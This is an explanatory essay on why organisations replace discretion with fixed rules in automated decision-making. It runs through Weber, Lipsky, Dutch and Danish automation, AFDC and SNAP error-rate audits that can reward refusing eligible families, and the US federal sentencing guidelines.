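# Why organisations remove discretion from automated decisions, and whether machines able to weigh circumstances would change that

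## What discretion is, and how computers moved it away from the front line

Discretion is a decision-maker's authority to choose among outcomes based on the facts of the particular case. A judge has it when setting a sentence, and so does a welfare official who may excuse a missed deadline. Organisations that decide large numbers of cases have often replaced this authority with fixed rules, and since the 1960s computers have made that much easier. Lawyers, economists and scholars of public administration disagree about whether this is an improvement. Fixed rules are predictable and treat like cases alike, but they also produce results that nobody who looked at the case would defend. Much of the argument has assumed that looking at a case takes a trained person's time. Software that can read a file and weigh its contents puts that assumption in doubt, and raises the question of how much the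 argument for rules depended on cost.

Suppose a woman loses her job and has 30 days to claim a benefit, but claims on day 41 because she spent three weeks in hospital. If the law requires the office to refuse every claim made after day 30, it contains a rule, which is a norm whose content the lawmaker settled before the case arose. If the law requires a claim "within a reasonable time", it contains a standard, whose content somebody has to work out in each case. The official who handles her claim under the standard has discretion. An official applying the rule also has discretion if the law adds a hardship clause, which allows departures from the rule when its result would be unreasonably harsh.

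Context-sensitivity, as distinct from discretion, is the ability of a person or system to notice relevant facts that no rule listed in advance and to let them change the outcome. If a legislature made hospital stays an exception to the deadline rule, a clerk with a checklist could help this claimant. But the next claimant may be late because she was sitting beside a dying child, and somebody has to see that her case resembles the first one. An office can have discretion without this ability, since an official with full power to excuse the delay but only four minutes per file may never open the hospital's letter. Another official may read the letter and see why it matters, but have no power to act on it. Empathy, which means understanding a person's situation from their point of view, matters here only when it can change the decision, because a kindly worded refusal still leaves the claimant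 without the money.

### Weber: decision "without regard for persons"

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why offices decide impersonally. In the chapter "Bureaucracy" of *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968), he attributed the spread of bureaucracy to its technical superiority over older forms of administration, which he compared to the superiority of machines over hand production. Bureaucratic officials follow calculable rules and decide "without regard for persons". Weber contrasted them with the lords of older societies, whose decisions followed sympathy, favour and gratitude. Such a lord might excuse the late claimant because he liked her, whereas the 30-day rule denies the benefit to anyone who claims late, including the official's own cousin.

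Part of the attraction was economic. Businesses in a capitalist economy need to know in advance what an office will do and how quickly, and on Weber's account a bureaucracy becomes more predictable the more completely it excludes love, hatred and anything else that can't be calculated. The other part was political. People in a mass democracy demand equality before the law, and they abhor privilege and the handling of business "from case to case".

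Weber also saw drawbacks in bureaucracy. He remarked, in a parenthesis, that it hinders handling business in the way best suited to the individual case, and he thought that formal equality before the law did little for people without property. He also didn't equate bureaucracy with mechanical rule-following. He wrote that every bureaucratic act has reasons behind it that are open to rational debate, and that these may be a norm that covers the case or a weighing of ends and means. So an official who excused the late claim for a reason she could state, and would apply to a stranger, would still be a bureaucrat in Weber's sense. He contrasted bureaucracy with favour, so his account leaves more room for judgement than his comparison of bureaucracy to a machine suggests.

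### Lipsky: policy made at the counter

Weber described an ideal type, while Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, looked at what American teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges did at work. These front-line officials, whom Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, apply the policy and deal with the person concerned. He argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature intended.

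Front-line staff have discretion partly because rules never fit every case and partly, less obviously, because there are too many rules to follow. Welfare departments had encyclopaedic regulations that changed constantly, so staff could follow only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw committing an infraction. Adding rules therefore does not necessarily reduce discretion. Some of the work also calls for a response to the human side of a situation, which nobody knew how to write down as a procedure.

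Officials were also short of time. Lipsky wrote that they should respond to the individual, but that caseloads force them to process people in categories. At best they do this in roughly fair ways, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. This makes discretion as it stood harder to defend, because the claimant with the hospital letter often faced an official who had the authority to help her but no time to find out that she needed it.

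Managers tried to restrict this freedom, and front-line staff found ways to resist. For example, American veterans' hospitals had a rule against treating outpatients, except for tests before a planned admission. Doctors used the exception for patients they did not intend to admit. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, the number of "pre-admission" patients at one of them fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 of those patients moved directly to the new programme. Reformers alternated between cutting discretion to make decisions more impartial and restoring it to make them more compassionate. Lipsky did not expect technology to settle this conflict, because he thought American society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

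### Bovens and Zouridis: from the street to the system

The handover had already begun in the Netherlands, where Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed two agencies through three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, case managers handle every case, and any computers are used to store data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through fixed templates, and the software proposes or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, officials handle individual cases only when a citizen objects, and the organisation consists mainly of the people who build and run the system, their managers and a help desk.

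Student grants went through all three. Officials at the old grants department judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They knew many of the students, sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept no proper accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education. Both the kindness and the prejudice depended on facts that no rule had listed.

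The department brought in machines in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But printed decisions need standard categories, and these need a standard assessment, which determines in advance what facts the office will collect. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and from then on students reached a human decision-maker only by lodging an objection. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the staff who had typed in the forms began to disappear.

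Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 Dutch law treated speeding as a criminal offence, so a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why the driver had been speeding. That year the legislature moved such offences into administrative law. Cameras photographed number plates, and computers at a central collection agency turned the files into fines. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now cost a fixed sum whatever the circumstances. A prosecutor might once have reduced the fine for a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not permit this. At first the penalty notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

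Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who must decide what a vague term in a statute means before anyone can program it. The grant system, for example, applied a reading of the travel-expense rules that the administrative court rejected. Calling this "discretion" stretches the word a little, because a designer chooses one reading for every claimant at once, without seeing evidence of each claimant's circumstances, such as the hospital letter. That is closer to legislating than to deciding a case, and Bovens and Zouridis say as much when they ask for parliamentary scrutiny of such software.

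They saw benefits as well as losses in the change. Software does not take account of who came by car, and they cited research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once an expert system supported the whole decision. Where the system supported only part of it, officials relied on it too heavily, and most of the errors occurred there. They also warned of "digital rigidity", a kind of arbitrariness that comes from ignoring circumstances rather than from partiality. Their remedies included hardship clauses, public access to the decision trees, and a guarantee that staff would assess a person's situation on request. They limited the argument to "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of similar cases under law with an if-then structure, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

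*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), an update, shows how much those factories had automated. Computers made 77% of Dutch decisions on child-benefit applications in 2014, and settled about 90% of 11 million annual tax returns. Some of the software was so old that even IT experts could hardly trace its decision rules. When officials withdrew a mistaken decision, they could not always delete its code from the system and had to attach a note instead. Zouridis and colleagues concluded that hard cases had become more difficult to empathise with, but that the agencies had become fairer and faster in many other respects. They also report a dissenting study by Frans Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, who found that officials in such agencies keep some leeway and that the technology merely hides it. An official who chooses what information to enter still has some influence on the decision.

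### Denmark: laws written for computers

Software of this kind needs laws written as if-then rules, and a parliament can deliberately write them that way. In January 2018 the Danish government and six other parties signed the *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*, which required all new legislation from 1 July 2018 to be "digital by default". As a general rule, lawmakers should use objective criteria that a computer can apply, and should design laws so that authorities can check claims against public registers for fraud and error. The agreement keeps discretion where professional judgement is necessary, such as in cases about a child's welfare. It justifies automating simple cases partly on the grounds, which Lipsky would have recognised, that this gives specialists more time for difficult ones.

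The Agency for Digitisation's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) recommends that ministries use wording such as "more than 250 calendar days per year", which anyone can check, rather than "majority of the year", which leaves room for interpretation. Such a change can also alter who qualifies, since somebody with 200 days meets the second test on any ordinary reading but fails the first. Under the guidance, ministries consider whether they can word a law "so as to minimise discretion". It also suggests manual handling for a "residual group" that the main criteria do not fit. Whether an official considers the late claimant's circumstances then depends on whether the drafters foresaw the need for such a group.

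Sometimes the substance of the law changes too. The agency's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) describes how Denmark came to enforce low-emission zones by camera. The new law makes a vehicle's owner liable unless the driver accepts responsibility, so the authorities do not have to find out who was driving, and enforcement is almost fully automatic. The evaluation found that the policy had made some difference to new laws and little to existing ones, though this finding rests largely on the impressions of the officials responsible for drafting. Lawyers have mixed views of the policy. *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* acknowledges the gains in efficiency and equal treatment but raises concerns about an over-simplified law.

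### Does automation make officials more rigid?

*Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) tested whether the officials who remain become stricter, as one would expect, by surveying inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Of the 549 who completed the survey in 2018, 82 used INSPECT, a system that turned an inspector's observations into a verdict on whether a business complied with the law. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission for an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

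The survey measured three aspects of an inspector's style: strictness about rules and sanctions, "facilitation" (explaining the rules and weighing mitigating circumstances), and "accommodation" (taking account of other people's views, such as those of fellow inspectors). De Boer and Raaphorst predicted that users of the system would be stricter and score lower on the other two. Users were stricter, but they also scored higher on accommodation and showed no detectable difference on facilitation. They felt they had less discretion, but this feeling did not explain their greater strictness.

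The associations are weak, and two of them (accommodation and perceived discretion) are significant only at the 10% level. A one-time survey cannot show that the system caused anything, and with 82 users it could easily have missed a modest drop in facilitation. INSPECT also kept a human inspector in the restaurant kitchen, so the result applies to screen-level work and hardly at all to a fine that no official ever sees. Still, it gives some reason to separate two meanings of "rigid", because an inspector can insist more on the rules without becoming less willing to hear why somebody broke them.

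### Seven motives

Operators, the organisations that deploy a decision system and set what it may do, have several reasons for removing discretion, and the reason they give publicly may not be their actual one. A machine that could weigh the hospital stay cheaply and well would remove some of these reasons but not others.

- Cost per decision: reading the hospital's letter takes an official's time, and comparing two dates takes almost none.
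- Audit: a reviewer can check a decision against a rule without having to repeat the judgement.
- Equal treatment: two people in the same position get the same answer, whoever opens the file.
- Control of staff and policy: legislators and managers want the policy they chose, and Lipsky found front-line officials making their own.
- Avoidance of blame: whoever followed the rule can point to it when the result is bad.
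- Revenue: every excused delay is a benefit to pay, and every excused offence is a fine forgone.
- Resistance to manipulation: once a hospital stay excuses a late claim, some people will invent one.

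## American welfare offices: audits that punish generosity more than refusal

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main American cash benefit for poor families, most of them single mothers and their children, from 1935 until Congress replaced it in 1996. States ran the programme, and the federal government refunded about 55% of what they paid out. In 1980 AFDC supported 11.1 million people and cost $12.5 billion. By then welfare offices had taken most of the discretion away from front-line staff, partly because of how federal auditors counted mistakes.

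Simon (1983), in *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System*, described the result from his work as a lawyer for welfare recipients in Boston between 1979 and 1981. One woman lost her grant because she could not produce a recent letter confirming that one of her four children was enrolled at school. It was August, and the school office was closed. She had brought letters from the other three schools, and had brought all four letters three times in the previous six months. When the office reopened, she took the missing letter to her caseworker, who said it was too late: "There is nothing I can do." The caseworker later told Simon she had meant that she herself could do nothing. A different unit would have reinstated the woman at once if she had filed a new application.

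### From social workers to clerks

Until the early 1960s AFDC regulations were short, and federal administrators expected front-line staff to interpret them according to the programme's purposes. They wanted professional social workers to do this, but in 1960 only 1.2% of caseworkers had completed the two years of graduate training. A caseworker interviewed the applicant, visited her home, and was supposed to believe her unless there was reason to doubt her. The grant could reflect particular needs, so a diabetic might get extra money for food, and a mother without a washing machine might get help with laundry.

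From the late 1960s most states replaced these additions with a flat grant based only on family size. Rules replaced standards elsewhere too. Offices had once ignored the value of a car if the applicant "needed" it, and now they ignored it if the car was worth less than $1,500. Applicants also had to document almost everything they said. Massachusetts gave them a list of 30 documents the office might ask for. A typical applicant had to supply about half, which meant dealing with five or six other bureaucracies, and she had to prove much of it again at least twice a year.

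In 1972 the federal government ordered states to separate financial assistance from social services, and nearly all the staff with social work qualifications or ambitions moved to social services. The jobs they left became clerical, with titles such as "eligibility technician". A Massachusetts official told Simon that the department wanted to replace "people who think like social workers" with "people who think like bank tellers".

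The new staff worked from handbooks, one of which required them to estimate monthly income by adding up the last three weekly pay slips, dividing by three and multiplying by 4.3. For somebody who earned $100 a week but worked only three weeks a month, this gave $430 instead of $300, so the grant was too small. In a real case of this kind, the staff member knew the result contradicted the regulation but felt bound by the handbook.

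### How quality control worked

From the 1960s the federal government gradually replaced its long-standing audits of AFDC files with a statistical system called "quality control", a term borrowed from industry. Reviewers drew a sample of families receiving AFDC. They checked each file, investigated the family's circumstances, usually at greater length than the caseworker had, and decided what the office should have paid. From the sample they estimated the state's error rate, the share of its total AFDC spending that had been paid wrongly. The government then set a tolerance for error, which was 4% for fiscal year 1984, and threatened to withhold its contribution to erroneous payments above that level.

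*Management of the AFDC Program* records that courts struck down an early version of the penalties because the tolerance levels were arbitrary. Congress later wrote targets into law, but by 1983 no state had lost money under them, partly because states met the targets and partly because the federal department could waive the penalty. The threat of a penalty could still change a state's priorities. After the department announced in 1979 that Massachusetts had an error rate of 14.9% and faced penalties of nearly $5 million, reducing errors became the state's top priority in welfare.

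In 1973, reviewers nationwide found errors in 41% of cases and 17% of spending. GAO's *Managing Welfare* (1986), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that by 1984 error rates in AFDC, Medicaid and food stamps had dropped to nearly half their original levels. These drops overstate how much more careful offices had become. Simon cites an estimate by the consultants Touche Ross that a third of the fall in AFDC case errors between 1973 and 1976 came from turning standards into rules, which leave a reviewer less to dispute. Another study attributed half of the fall in overpayments between 1975 and 1977 to reviewers' growing caseloads, which left them less time for each family, so they found fewer mistakes.

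Many errors were also "paper errors", omissions that made no difference to the grant, which accounted for 41% of the Massachusetts error rate. The files lacked proof that a recipient had a Social Security number, or had registered for a work programme that helped few of the people registered. In Simon's experience, most of the missing numbers belonged to children too young for school. Federal reviewers blamed the department for most of these omissions, but the department responded by pulling every file and threatening to stop the grants of families whose proof was missing.

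### Why demanding more proof paid

The penalties applied only to money an office had paid out. Reviewers at first ignored refusals. Later they looked at some, usually only by reading the file, but a state still paid no penalty for turning away a family that qualified. Federal officials said the law allowed them to withhold refunds only for improper payments. Simon thought this disingenuous, because the same law gave them broad powers over how states ran the programme.

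Suppose 1,000 families apply to an office for a grant of $300 a month, and 900 of them qualify. The office pays all 900, plus 60 of the 100 who don't qualify. It then starts requiring one more document. Of the families being paid, 30 ineligible ones drop out, and so do 90 eligible ones who can't get the document in time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible families paid | 900 | 810 |
| Ineligible families paid | 60 | 30 |
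| Error rate in the audit | 60 of 960, or 6.3% | 30 of 840, or 3.6% |
| Wrong decisions, including refusals | 60 | 120 |

With a tolerance of 4%, the office avoids a penalty of about $3,600 a month, and the state saves its 45% share of 120 grants, another $16,200. The audit records an improvement because improper payments have fallen by $9,000 a month, but eligible families have lost $27,000 and the number of wrong decisions has doubled.

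Turning away eligible families does not by itself lower the rate. If the extra document had deterred 90 eligible families and nobody else, the rate would have risen to 6.9%, because the same improper payments would have been a larger share of a smaller total. A demand for proof lowers the rate when it deters a larger *proportion* of ineligible applicants than of eligible ones. Since most applicants are eligible, it can lower the rate even while deterring a greater number of eligible applicants than ineligible ones.

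Some evidence suggests that offices behaved this way. Simon cites a statistical analysis of data from 1975 to 1977 that suggested a "fairly severe tradeoff" between correcting overpayments and correcting errors against recipients. In Massachusetts, reviewers often cited staff for mishandling bank accounts that a relative had opened in a child's name. Under the regulation, staff had to decide whether the money was "actually and currently available" to the family, which took some legal analysis and investigation. The reviewers did not explain how they had decided this themselves, and some staff responded by counting every account.

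Staff also neglected duties that the audit did not measure. Massachusetts had recently settled a lawsuit by promising to respond on time to requests such as replacing a stolen cheque, but the campaign against paper errors took up the time staff needed to do this. Simon drew here on Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky's critique of the system, *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy* (1983). He cited it for the claim that the reforms had made benefits less accessible by complicating applications and reducing the help that staff gave.

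The financial gain was modest. Touche Ross estimated that savings across 15 states exceeded the extra administrative costs by about $80 million over roughly three years, at a time when AFDC cost $7 billion to $10 billion a year. Savings exceeded costs in only nine of the 15 states, and Touche Ross accepted the auditors' definition of an error without questioning it.

### Why welfare-rights lawyers wanted rules

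Caseworkers had often used the discretion they lost to police the poor. "Man-in-the-house" rules disqualified families because of the mother's sexual conduct, and welfare workers forced their way into homes at night to look for evidence. "Suitable home" regulations required mothers to be adequate parents and homemakers, terms general enough to cover almost any prejudice. In a 1971 study of Virginia, which Simon cites, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw found offices refusing benefits to children born outside marriage. One official explained that "there's the law and there's how you do things". Simon called some of the conduct of those years racist but denied that it was arbitrary, because officials were applying the wrong norms consistently enough.

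In the 1960s, lawyers for recipients therefore attacked discretion and asked for rules. Conservatives who wanted to cut costs and discipline staff later took up the same argument. The Supreme Court rejected man-in-the-house rules in 1968. Two years later, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it required a hearing before an office could cut off a family's aid. Simon writes in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration* that people often credit this decision with extending the rule of law to welfare.

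Recipients did gain from the change. Simon accepted that they faced less moralising and invasion of privacy, and depended less on an official's personal favour. Around 1960, no more than half of the eligible families in New York City received AFDC, while the estimated national share was 87% in 1975 and 74% in 1976. Simon attributed most of the increase to legal aid, community groups and weaker stigma. The figures compare a city with a country, but they don't fit easily with the claim that the rules simply shut people out. Much of Simon's evidence against the new system came from clients who had lost something, and he warned that such cases might not be representative.

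He wanted skilled staff with more room for judgement, but admitted that his argument for them was speculative. The case against the audit does not depend on that argument. The government could have banned midnight raids without penalising only overpayments, and even a system made entirely of rules could have penalised states for wrongful refusals too.

### Food assistance since 2025

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helped 42.4 million Americans buy groceries in fiscal 2025, at a cost of $95.8 billion. States decide who qualifies and for how much, but the federal government has always paid for the benefits. States with high error rates already faced penalties, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) explains, but the budget law of July 2025, Public Law 119–21, increased their financial risk by making states pay part of the benefits according to their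 payment error rate.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The charge begins on 1 October 2027, the start of fiscal 2028. For that year, a state can choose to use its error rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026. From fiscal 2029, the charge depends on the error rate three years earlier. A late amendment delays the charge for the states with the highest error rates. A rate of 13.33% or more in fiscal 2025 delays it until fiscal 2029, and a rate that high in fiscal 2026 delays it until fiscal 2030.

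*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute paper, works out what the formula rewards. Auditors take the gap between what each sampled household received and what it was entitled to, add up the gaps, and divide by the benefits paid. They ignore gaps of up to $58 a month if the household was eligible. Underpayments count too, and they raise the rate more than overpayments of the same size. If a household is entitled to $300, paying it $400 produces an error of 100/400, or 25%, while paying it $200 produces an error of 100/200, or 50%. A state can even lower its rate slightly by overpaying an eligible household by $58, because this adds to the benefits paid without counting as an error.

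So the formula favours generosity towards households already on the programme. It does not count households that a state wrongly refuses. The federal government measures such mistakes in a separate "case and procedural error rate", but attaches no comparable penalty to it, as Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) point out in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. They were writing for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the charge.

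Corinth objects to the common claim that states therefore gain by refusing people. Enrolling a household lowers a state's error rate whenever the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below that rate. If the rate is 10%, enrolling a pensioner on a fixed income with an expected error of 2% lowers it, while enrolling a waiter whose hours change every week, with an expected error of 20%, raises it. The risk of refusal falls on eligible people whose circumstances are hard to verify, who are also the people a document rule serves worst. Once the charge begins, a state that owes a share will also pay part of every household's benefit, including benefits it calculates correctly.

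### How states have responded

The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026), the department responsible for SNAP. Based on the 2025 figures, 35 states would have to pay, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate the total at roughly $9 billion in the first year.

Arizona responded much as Massachusetts had in 1979. Arizona demanded proof of who lived in a household even when nobody had reason to doubt the applicant, and some applicants said they needed a signed statement from someone who could confirm they lived alone. The state had recently laid off hundreds of eligibility workers, so people who had the documents could not always get through by telephone for the required interview. The number of Arizonans receiving SNAP fell by half in ten months. Arizona has since dropped the household rule.

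Other states have moved in the same direction. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*, a survey of 39 states conducted with the Urban Institute in May and June 2026, found that 29 were relying less on applicants' own statements or considering it. Fifteen said they were paying less attention to issuing benefits on time. Most were also retraining staff. CBPP's *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026) counted roughly 100 bills in 35 states, and named seven states that had passed laws requiring new citizenship checks on applicants who are US citizens.

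In the year to November 2026, 5.5 million people lost SNAP, according to PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026). It is uncertain how many lost it because of the error rate, since the same law also extended work requirements and excluded some refugees. Corinth compared states by how much they stood to gain from a lower error rate. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the number of households on SNAP fell by an average of 10.3% in the states with the strongest incentive (9.0% without Arizona), 7.0% in states with error rates already below 6%, and 7.2% in states with error rates above 13.33%. He found no significant difference between the groups, though his method could not detect a response that all states shared.

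Supporters of the charge argue that states should bear some of the cost of mistakes because they decide who gets the money. Boccia and Turman (2026) make this case for the libertarian Cato Institute in *States Are Gaming SNAP Error Rates to Avoid Federal Penalties*, and they mainly object to the exemption for high error rates. New Mexico's programme director admitted to a "balancing act" of reducing the state's errors, but not before the end of fiscal 2026. New Jersey more than halved its rate, from 14.33% to 6.86%, and may owe about $100 million as a result.

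A well-run office can evidently pay benefits more accurately and also treat applicants better. Iowa HHS's *Iowa's SNAP Error Rate Below 6%* (2026) credits clearer policies, staff training and better case review for the low rate. Idaho's payment error rate was 3.85% in fiscal 2025, and its case and procedural error rate was 18.4% in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* tables for 2024. Georgia's rates were 15.21% and 82.3%. The second measure includes procedural mistakes, so Georgia's figure does not mean that it wrongly refused four applicants in five.

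Luck also affects what a state owes, because its error rate is estimated from a sample. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found that states' bills will vary considerably from year to year by chance alone. Nebraska's rate, 5.90%, is a tenth of a point below the level at which it would have to pay. In early December 2026 the charge was still due to start on time, and Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, were urging Congress not to use the farm bill to delay it.

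Automation has so far gone mainly into finding payment errors. Of the 39 states that APHSA surveyed, 32 were using or considering AI or automation to reduce these errors, and 16 already had tools that flag risky cases for review. Pennsylvania's case checker flagged more than 1,000 cases during a two-month pilot, according to the Times Observer's *State unveils system to reduce SNAP error rates* (2025). In Michigan, where staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, an official told state senators that an AI case reader would scan every case before benefits were paid and pick those most likely to contain a payment error. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that staff still make the decisions. It also describes the state's earlier automated system for unemployment benefits, which accused thousands of people of fraud.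 The state auditor later reviewed 22,000 of those cases and found no fraud in 93%.

Software that can read every file before payment could also recheck refusals, but Michigan has less reason to use it for that. Under Corinth's formula, reinstating a wrongly refused family would lower the state's error rate only if the family's circumstances were easy to verify. At its 2025 error rate, Michigan would also have to pay 10% of that family's benefit.

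## US federal sentencing: removing judges' discretion for the sake of equal treatment

Welfare-rights lawyers attacked caseworkers' discretion because it let prejudice in. In the early 1970s Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, made a similar complaint about judges' discretion in sentencing. Congress acted on his complaint in 1984. Lawmakers mainly wanted equal treatment, and saving money had little to do with their decision.

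Frankel had to sentence somebody within a week or two of becoming a judge in 1965. He recalled that nothing in law school had prepared him and that few of his colleagues knew more than he did (Frankel, 1986). The law allowed him to give a bank robber anything from no prison time to 25 years. He soon decided that the sentence depended less on the robber or the robbery than on the judge's "views, predilections, and biases". He observed that judges had more rules for setting damages for a bent fender or a spoiled shipment of potatoes than for sentencing.

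### The case against sympathy

Frankel's book *Criminal Sentences* (1973) describes a judge who had decided to sentence a defendant to four years, but gave him five after the man used his right to address the court to read out a speech abusing the judge and the trial. Adelman and Deitrich (2008), in *Marvin Frankel's Mistakes and the Need to Rethink Federal Sentencing*, doubt that this was arbitrary. They point out that under the later guidelines a defendant who fails to accept responsibility typically faces a sentence nearly 30% longer, a bigger increase than the 25% this judge added. But a defendant can learn of the guideline penalty in advance, and it doesn't depend on how easily a particular judge takes offence.

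The same reasoning applies to kindness. If a judge takes a year off a sentence because the defendant's story moves him, another defendant with the same story and a less sympathetic judge serves a year more. Sympathy may also depend on how well defendants speak, or on whether the judge recognises the kind of life they describe, and a defendant who receives less of it has no way of knowing. Frankel relied largely on anecdotes for these claims. Later experiments, first with judges and then with language models, tested how far sympathy changes a ruling.

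Frankel cited the example of men who refused the draft on principle. Some judges gave them the maximum sentence and others almost no prison time. Whichever judges were right, he argued, the sentences reflected the judges' own views of the offence when they should have reflected the community's. James Bennett, a former director of the federal prison system, counted unequal sentences among the major causes of prison riots.

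An experiment that Frankel helped to organise seemed to confirm the problem. The researchers sent identical case files to 50 federal judges in and around New York and asked each judge for a sentence. In one case the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Disagreement was widespread among the judges. But the experiment probably overstated the differences in real courtrooms, because the judges never saw a defendant or heard a lawyer. They also made different assumptions about parole, so two judges who wanted a man to serve the same time might have given different sentences.

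Frankel wanted an expert commission to write "a detailed chart or calculus" for judges, with numerical grades wherever possible. He thought computers would help the commission think in an orderly way. He still wanted sentences for the same crime to differ according to individual characteristics, but the guidelines would set the approximate weight of each characteristic, so that the weights no longer varied "with judicial tastes".

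In *The computer*, a chapter of *Limits to Pain* (1981), the criminologist Nils Christie warned that computers would push courts towards predefined categories, until a judge had no need to see the parties. Bagaric and Wolf argued in *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) that computers could make sentencing more transparent and predictable.

Frankel also knew that limiting judges' discretion might mean harsh sentences. He thought the United States imprisoned more people, for longer, than any other country, and he hoped a commission would gradually persuade legislators to be less harsh. But he said that if he had to choose, he would prefer less disparity, "even with legislatively decreed harshness", to wide discretion.

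### How the table works

The main sponsors of the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 were the liberal Democrat Edward Kennedy and the conservative Republican Strom Thurmond. Liberals objected mostly to unequal treatment, and conservatives also thought judges were too lenient. The Act abolished parole and created the United States Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect on 1 November 1987 and bound judges until 2005.

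The guidelines centre on a table with 258 boxes. Its 43 rows are offence levels, which measure the seriousness of the crime, and its six columns are criminal history categories. Each box contains a sentencing range in months. Congress required that the top of a range exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

Suppose a man pleads guilty to selling 250 grams of powder cocaine to an undercover agent. He has already served two six-month jail terms for theft. The calculation below uses the drug quantities in force since 2014.

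| Fact | Effect |
|---|---|
| 250 grams of cocaine | Offence level 18 |
| Pleads guilty promptly and accepts responsibility | Minus 3, giving level 15 |
| Two earlier six-month jail terms | 4 points, giving category III |
| Level 15, category III | 24 to 30 months |

The statute on its own would allow any sentence up to 20 years.

Suppose he is also the only person looking after a mother with dementia. Under the original guidelines, "family ties and responsibilities" were "not ordinarily relevant" to whether a judge should go outside the range. The same applied to a defendant's age, education and vocational skills, mental and emotional condition, physical condition, employment record and ties to the community. The Commission later added military service and charitable work, and it ruled out a deprived upbringing ("lack of guidance as a youth") altogether. Judges could never consider race,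 sex, national origin, creed, religion or socio-economic status. In 2010 the Commission relaxed its position on age, health and military service, but not on family.

There is an egalitarian argument for this list, even though it looks heartless when applied to the man with the sick mother. Defendants with degrees, steady jobs and respectable families are mostly better off, so a judge who reduces sentences for such things mainly helps the prosperous. On this view, the rule protects defendants who have nobody to write to the judge on their behalf.

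The word "ordinarily" left judges some discretion. They could impose a sentence outside the range, called a "departure", if the case was atypical in a way the Commission had not adequately considered. The Commission expected these departures to be rare, and by the mid-1990s judges were making them in 10–12% of cases. Judges departed in nearly another 20% of cases because the defendant had helped to prosecute somebody else, but they could do that only if the prosecutor asked. In a 1996 survey, 73% of federal trial judges said that mandatory guidelines were unnecessary.

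### Did judges become more alike?

The best early test relied on the fact that many federal courts assign cases to judges at random. Over enough cases, every judge in an office should receive roughly the same mix of crimes and defendants, so a lasting difference in their average sentences must come from the judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, applied this to 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993, leaving out offices where assignment did not appear to be random. They used a statistical model to separate real differences between judges from chance, since even identical judges would have slightly different averages.

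| | 1986–87 | 1988–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap between two judges in the same office | 17% | 11% |
| The same gap in months | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Average sentence, counting acquittals and dismissals as zero | 29 months | 35 months |

Judges' sentences became more alike during the guidelines period, and the change is too large to attribute to chance. When Anderson and colleagues followed the same judges over time, the gap between them fell from 17–18% to between 8% and 13%. But their most cautious comparison, which left out the transitional year of 1988, showed a smaller fall that could have been due to chance.

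It is less clear how much of this the guidelines caused. Only about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 came under the guidelines, because they applied only to crimes committed after they took effect and many courts were waiting for a ruling on whether they were constitutional. In 1986 Congress had also created severe mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which left judges less room to differ. The figures also measure the sentences judges announced rather than the time prisoners served. Before 1987 a parole board used its own grid to decide when to release most prisoners, and this may already have evened out some of the differences between sentences.

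The choice of judge was never the main reason sentences differed, since crimes differ far more than judges do. An early version of *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) compared 42 judges in 1984–85 and 1994–95. The judge accounted for about 2.3% of the variation in sentences in the first period and 1.1% in the second. Anderson and colleagues seem right to reply that even a small share of the variation can mean months in prison for a particular defendant.

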